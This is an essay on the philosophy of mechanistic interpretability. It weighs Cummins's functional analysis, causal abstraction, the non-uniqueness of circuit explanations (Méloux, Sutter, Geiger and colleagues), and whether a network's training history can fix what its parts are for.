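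They claim that knowing how a system's parts work together has three practical benefits. We can better predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs, and we can control it by changing the relevant part. Better prediction and control should also make the system safer, because nobody can test it on every possible input. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene.

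CLIP is some evidence for the claim about prediction. The curve circuit mainly shows that detailed analysis is possible, and Kästner and Crook call it a proof of principle. The circuit covers one capacity in the first five layers of one network, whereas they want explanations that capture the functional structure of whole models. They acknowledge that such research requires a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and they want it to supplement the older methods, not replace them.

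### What is the structure of a network?

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) makes a similar proposal but asks more directly whether a neural network is a mechanism. The question arises because a mechanism has physical parts, while a network is a set of mathematical operations that many machines can carry out. In a footnote, Rabiza assumes that neurons count as parts because they are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware.

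This assumption is doubtful for ordinary computers. The same part of a chip may do the arithmetic for one neuron and then for another, and a large model may spread a single layer over several chips. So a neuron need not correspond to a lasting piece of hardware in the way that the heart corresponds to a lump of muscle. Rabiza acknowledges later in the paper that networks seldom run on physical nodes of their own, except on special hardware modelled on the brain.

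Rabiza defends functional analysis in two ways. The first is that a functional description still places some limits on the hardware, which must distinguish the relevant states and process them in the right order. Rabiza therefore accepts Piccinini and Craver's label and calls analyses of networks "mechanism sketches", which leave out some structure on purpose. The second is that computers have the purpose of computing, so we can explain a computation by parts defined by their roles in it, as we do with the tape and reading device of an imaginary Turing machine.

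Whether circuit studies are sketches depends on what one counts as a network's structure. There are at least three candidates:

- **Chips** are the obvious physical parts, but details about them would hardly help to explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary". The model would prefer it on any machine that did the arithmetic correctly. Rabiza notes that hardware can matter when speed does, as in a self-driving car.
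- **Weights** stay the same from one input to the next once training is over, so they are the closest thing a network has to anatomy. The explanation of the curve circuit relies on them.
- **Activations** change with every input, so they are more like what the parts do than like the parts themselves. Activation patching intervenes on these.

If "structure" means the chips a model runs on, every circuit study is a sketch, but the omission is mostly harmless because, in Weiskopf's terms, it makes the explanation coarser without leaving out something that matters. If "structure" means the weights, the curve study already includes a good deal of it. The GPT-2 study includes less, because it did not cover the layers of neurons that the task also needs. In Weiskopf's terms, those layers do matter, so their absence is a much better reason to call a circuit study a sketch. It would also be a gap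 by Cummins's standards, because sub-capacities are missing.

### Are networks too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole project of mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a neural network is a complex system, with a huge number of components that affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. For example, meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere.

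Their most interesting argument is that an explanation short enough for people to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.

They also point to disappointing results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

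Kästner and Crook had answered the general worry a year earlier. They said researchers do not need to examine every parameter, because patterns involving many parameters often recur, as in the curve circuit, and because software can do some of the searching. An explanation can also be useful without describing the lowest level of detail. They thought that whether networks can be divided into components with different roles was a matter of degree that only research could settle. They were more hopeful about networks than about brains, since researchers can read every weight in a network and perform almost any experiment on it.

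The argument about length is a strong objection to explaining a whole model briefly, but a weaker one to functional analysis, which explains one capacity at a time. The curve circuit supports both sides. A short explanation was enough to rebuild a working curve detector, but the copy had trouble with colour and texture, which shows that the explanation missed some of the complications, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

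They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. They note that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, and conclude that organisation matters more than individual components. This is a problem for simple localisation, but Cummins would have no reason to object, since he also expected explanations to depend heavily on organisation. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, because Kästner and Crook count this top-down research as mechanistic interpretability.

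Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that neurons often respond to several unrelated things and so have no neat role. Nick Cammarata, first author on the curve studies, disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

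These findings support Kästner and Crook's view that research has to determine how far networks can be decomposed. They are also somewhat more encouraging than the two philosophers expected, who had warned against assuming that functions would map neatly onto neurons. But the findings do not rebut the argument about length. Even if every neuron has one clear function, a capacity may depend on so many neurons, connected in so many ways, that nobody could follow the full explanation.

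## Does a network have one correct functional analysis?

Cummins made functions relative to an analysis, so a network with several good analyses may have parts with several functions, and the analyses may conflict. Anyone who says that most neurons have one clear function is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that each neuron's function is settled.

### The objection that everything has a function

Critics have long complained that Cummins's definition assigns functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid, so under Cummins's definition it seems to have a function, though few people would say it does.

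Cummins replied that some analyses are much more interesting than others. The dirt's ability to block liquid is hardly simpler than, or different in kind from, the pipe's ability to control it, so this analysis is as uninteresting as the one about the noise of the circulatory system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Cummins the view that only researchers' interests decide which effects are genuine functions. This goes further than the 1975 article, where Cummins considered whether all such distinctions are arbitrary but could not take the idea seriously.

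A component can often have several functions without any conflict between them. Fagerberg and Garson describe a tempting view on which a cardiologist may say that the heart's function is to pump and a lung specialist that it is to bring nutrients to cells, and neither is more right. The two specialists are explaining slightly different things, as with the two roles of the induction heads in GPT-2 small. Two analyses conflict only if they explain the *same* capacity and disagree about how the system exercises it. Cummins required an analysis to explain the capacity adequately, but this does not guarantee that only one analysis can.

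### A network and a logic circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology to ask when a system really carries out a given procedure. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. For example, the answer is "yes" for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiley faces, but "no" if one of the smiley faces is replaced with a frowning face. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not learned it.

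A small logic circuit can do the task. Code the four objects as *A*1 to *A*4, each 0 or 1. Then:

- *B*1 is 1 if *A*1 = *A*2, and otherwise 0;
- *B*2 is 1 if *A*3 = *A*4, and otherwise 0;
- *C*, the answer, is 1 if *B*1 = *B*2, and otherwise 0.

This is a functional analysis of the capacity into three simple comparisons. To say what it would take for a neural network to work this way, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed system and a simpler model of it. It requires a way of translating the system's states into the model's states, and a way of matching interventions on one with interventions on the other. The model is a causal abstraction of the system if, for every permitted intervention,

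translation of the system's state after the intervention = the model's state after the matching intervention.

So the model has to be right about what happens when somebody interferes with the system, as well as about what normally happens.

Their example is a network with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Write ReLU(*z*) for the larger of *z* and 0. The first layer compares the objects in each pair:

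- *H*1 = ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2) and *H*2 = ReLU(*x*2 − *x*1);
- *H*3 = ReLU(*x*3 − *x*4) and *H*4 = ReLU(*x*4 − *x*3).

The second layer combines the results:

- *K*1 = ReLU(*H*1 + *H*2 − *H*3 − *H*4) and *K*2 = ReLU(*H*3 + *H*4 − *H*1 − *H*2);
- *K*3 = ReLU(*H*1 + *H*2) and *K*4 = ReLU(*H*3 + *H*4).

The output is *y* = ReLU(*K*1 + *K*2 − 0.99*K*3 − 0.99*K*4).

To translate, count *B*1 as 1 when *H*1 and *H*2 are equal, *B*2 as 1 when *H*3 and *H*4 are equal, and *C* as 1 when *y* is zero. With the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer should be 0:

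| Stage | Network | Logic circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | *H*1 = 1, *H*2 = 0 (unequal) | *B*1 = 0 |
| Second pair | *H*3 = 0, *H*4 = 0 (equal) | *B*2 = 1 |
| Second layer | *K*1 = 1, *K*2 = 0, *K*3 = 1, *K*4 = 0 | No counterpart |
| Output | *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 (above zero) | *C* = 0 |

We can intervene by activation patching, copying *H*1 and *H*2 from a run on the input 1, 1, 1, 1, where both are 0. Every neuron in the second layer then drops to 0, so *y* is 0 and the answer becomes 1. Setting *B*1 to 1 in the logic circuit also changes the answer to 1, as causal abstraction requires.

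### The same circuit in a system that works differently

Geiger and colleagues then describe a second system for the same task. It has a variable *D*1, which is 1 if *A*1 = *A*2, and a variable *D*2, which computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The output *C* copies *D*2, so nothing depends on *D*1.

We can describe this system as following the three-step procedure, even though it never compares the second pair separately. Let *B*1 be *D*1, and let *B*2 be 1 whenever *D*1 = *D*2. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, both *D*1 and *D*2 are 0, so *B*1 is 0, *B*2 is 1 and *C* is 0, as in the table. The values also match for every other input.

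Interventions also match, though awkwardly. To imitate setting *B*1 to 1, we have to fix *D*1 at 1 and replace the rule for *D*2 with one that depends only on the second pair. If the definition of causal abstraction allows such changes, the three-step circuit is a correct abstraction of both systems.

Real networks seem to need redescription, even though forbidding it would be simplest. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a network on this task and could not match *B*1 and *B*2 to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which treats certain combinations of neurons as the units. Some redescriptions therefore reveal how a network works, though others seem to impose a procedure on it.

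### How many explanations pass the tests?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single capacity pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit in it.

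They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Then they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron's activation can be any number, but a gate's output is 0 or 1, so there is a choice about which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.25 counts as 1, and an AND gate if only activations above 0.75 do. They found 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

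The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that behaved like those gates under interventions. Both fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

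These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might contain both copies, as a body contains two kidneys. They also required only that a circuit give the right answers in isolation, which was weak evidence in the GPT-2 study too.

The AND and OR readings are a more serious problem, because they give the same neuron different functions in explaining the same capacity. One could answer that the neuron averages its two inputs, and that both labels are rough descriptions of this. That would remove the conflict, but the explanation would lose the simple vocabulary of gates that made it easy to follow.

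### What if any redescription will do?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is quite general. If redescriptions can be as complicated as one likes, any procedure for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
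- every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to fit the steps of the procedure in the right order.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a complex enough redescription can recover whatever the procedure requires. If the layer also has a state that leads to each output, the redescription can select one that produces the output the procedure specifies. The redescription then performs most of the computation that we meant to attribute to the network.

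The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using the task of picking the right name. Their proposed procedure for the task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. They trained a flexible, non-linear redescription to find this variable in a layer, swapped its value between sentences, and checked whether the model's output changed as the procedure predicted. The output changed as predicted 100% of the time in untrained models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so we learn very little from the result about how they work.

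Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is also useful, because it shows how one could control a network through the variables of a procedure that people understand. Many philosophers think a causal explanation should provide this sort of control. But Geiger and colleagues admit that the interventions might be too complicated to carry out. Such control is also poor evidence about the network's own organisation, which is what Cummins wanted an analysis to describe.

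### Restricting the redescriptions

The most direct remedy is to allow only linear redescriptions, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. This restriction makes sense because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information in this form. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear redescriptions did badly at first and became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear redescription was nearly perfect throughout training.

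But networks do not have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose internal patterns are clearly non-linear, though they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model when they wrote. Even linear redescriptions seem to have learned some of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher on it than the model did. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend restricting redescriptions to linear ones only when researchers have reason to think that the features they are looking for are linear.

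Another remedy is to test an analysis on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear redescription on some names, and it failed when they tested it on others. Geiger and colleagues think such tests matter because we usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do next. If a child really uses the three-step procedure, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear methods helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

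This test seems the better guide because it does not assume how networks store information. But it cannot distinguish between two analyses that make the same predictions about every input and intervention anyone can try.

### Preferring the shortest description

Perhaps we should choose the shortest explanation. Geiger and colleagues give this idea some support. Both people and neural networks seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so the shortest account of a task may resemble what a good learner ends up doing.

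The length should include both the procedure and the redescription that connects it to the model. Otherwise, the procedure that Sutter and colleagues matched to random networks would look very short, even though it needed an elaborate non-linear redescription. Counting both would also favour the plain account of Geiger and colleagues' second system over the three-step account, which needs an extra rule to define *B*2.

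Cummins's three measures would favour the opposite choice, because the three-step circuit breaks the task into easier comparisons, whereas the plain account leaves *D*2 to do the whole task in one step. The three-step analysis is more interesting by Cummins's standards, even for a system that doesn't work that way. The third measure also favours complex organisation, which usually takes longer to describe. Since the measures don't assess truth, we can't use them to choose between rival analyses of a network.

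Description length is not a reliable way to choose between explanations either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also doubted that one explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it used one more neuron.

### Accepting more than one analysis

Sharkey and colleagues hope to divide networks into their natural parts, not just parts that are convenient for the researcher. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* more readily accepts several ways of dividing a network, each suited to a different purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

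This answer works well when the purposes differ, as when one researcher wants to explain the intact GPT-2 small and another wants to explain its self-repair. It works less well when safety depends on unfamiliar cases, because two analyses may predict a model's behaviour equally well on every test so far but disagree about an untested situation. If they do, at least one of them is wrong about something that matters for safety.

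In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way without choosing a description of how either one works. For each network, they make variants by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. If the variants' internal activity resembles the original's no more closely than the other network's does, they treat the two networks as using the same method.

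On the name task, the average score for sameness was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. So we can have evidence that two networks are organised differently even if several descriptions of each remain possible. However, the comparison uses a linear measure of similarity, so it also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

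### Malfunction and history

On a rival theory, a part's function depends on its history. This theory grew partly from a second objection to Cummins, that a part can have a function it is unable to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but biologists still say that pumping is its function. Cummins's definition implies that it is not, because a part must be capable of performing its function. Ruth Millikan argued that accounts that ignore history generally fail in such cases.

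On the selected-effect theory, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive, which is partly why animals have hearts now. A diseased heart has the same ancestry, so it has the same function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that a notion of normal function, perhaps based on selection, also has a place in explaining how bodies and brains work today. Most philosophers had thought Cummins's notion was enough for that.

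Some of Cummins's defenders accept that a heart that cannot pump has lost its function. A better reply is to specify the conditions under which a heart is capable of pumping. A failing heart may be unable to pump well unaided but able to do so with medicine or surgery. It then still has a capacity that helps to explain how the patient's blood could circulate properly, and calling it dysfunctional means that it needs more help than normal. This reply still requires a standard of what is normal, which either history or statistics could supply.

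The same question arises for networks. When an extra sentence mentions Mary a second time, GPT-2 small more often wrongly favours John. On Cummins's account, its heads may be working as they always do, by turning attention away from a repeated name, even though this gives the wrong answer here. But if their function is whatever training selected them for, and that was finding the right name, they have malfunctioned.

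### Could training decide what a part is for?

Cummins argued against appealing to history in biology. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, though they have no excess water to expel, and Cummins thought its presence almost certainly had the same explanation in both groups. An organism has the structure because its genetic plan specifies it. Mutations change the plan regardless of what the structure does, and natural selection can remove organisms with bad plans but cannot change a plan.

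In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock (1993) replied that this confuses how a plan first arises with why it lasts. A mutation may produce a better heart by chance, but later animals have that kind of heart partly because earlier ones pumped well. The effects of earlier hearts can therefore help explain why a particular heart exists, even though its own effects cannot.

Neural networks do not need this detour through ancestors. Most of them learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight according to its effect on the network's error:

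new weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the error rises as the weight increases.

What a weight does in a network therefore helps to cause that weight's later value. Cummins denied that a genetic plan could be affected in this way. Even if he is right about organisms, his argument is no reason to ignore a network's training history. This conclusion is an inference from the contrast between the two cases. McClamrock noted in passing that learning or training might let function affect structure within one individual, but neither philosopher discussed gradient descent.

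Training history could rule out some analyses. If a circuit can compute XOR in isolation but never affected the error during training, that ability is an accident. Researchers can check this more easily than biologists can, because they can save copies of a network as it learns and see when a component began to affect the error.

But training history would not settle other disputes. Gradient descent responds to the numbers a neuron produces, so it gives no reason to read the neuron as an AND gate rather than an OR gate. The heads that turn attention away from John raise a similar difficulty. If avoiding repeated names and finding the right name nearly always went together in the training text, training rewarded both, and we cannot tell from the history alone which is the heads' function.
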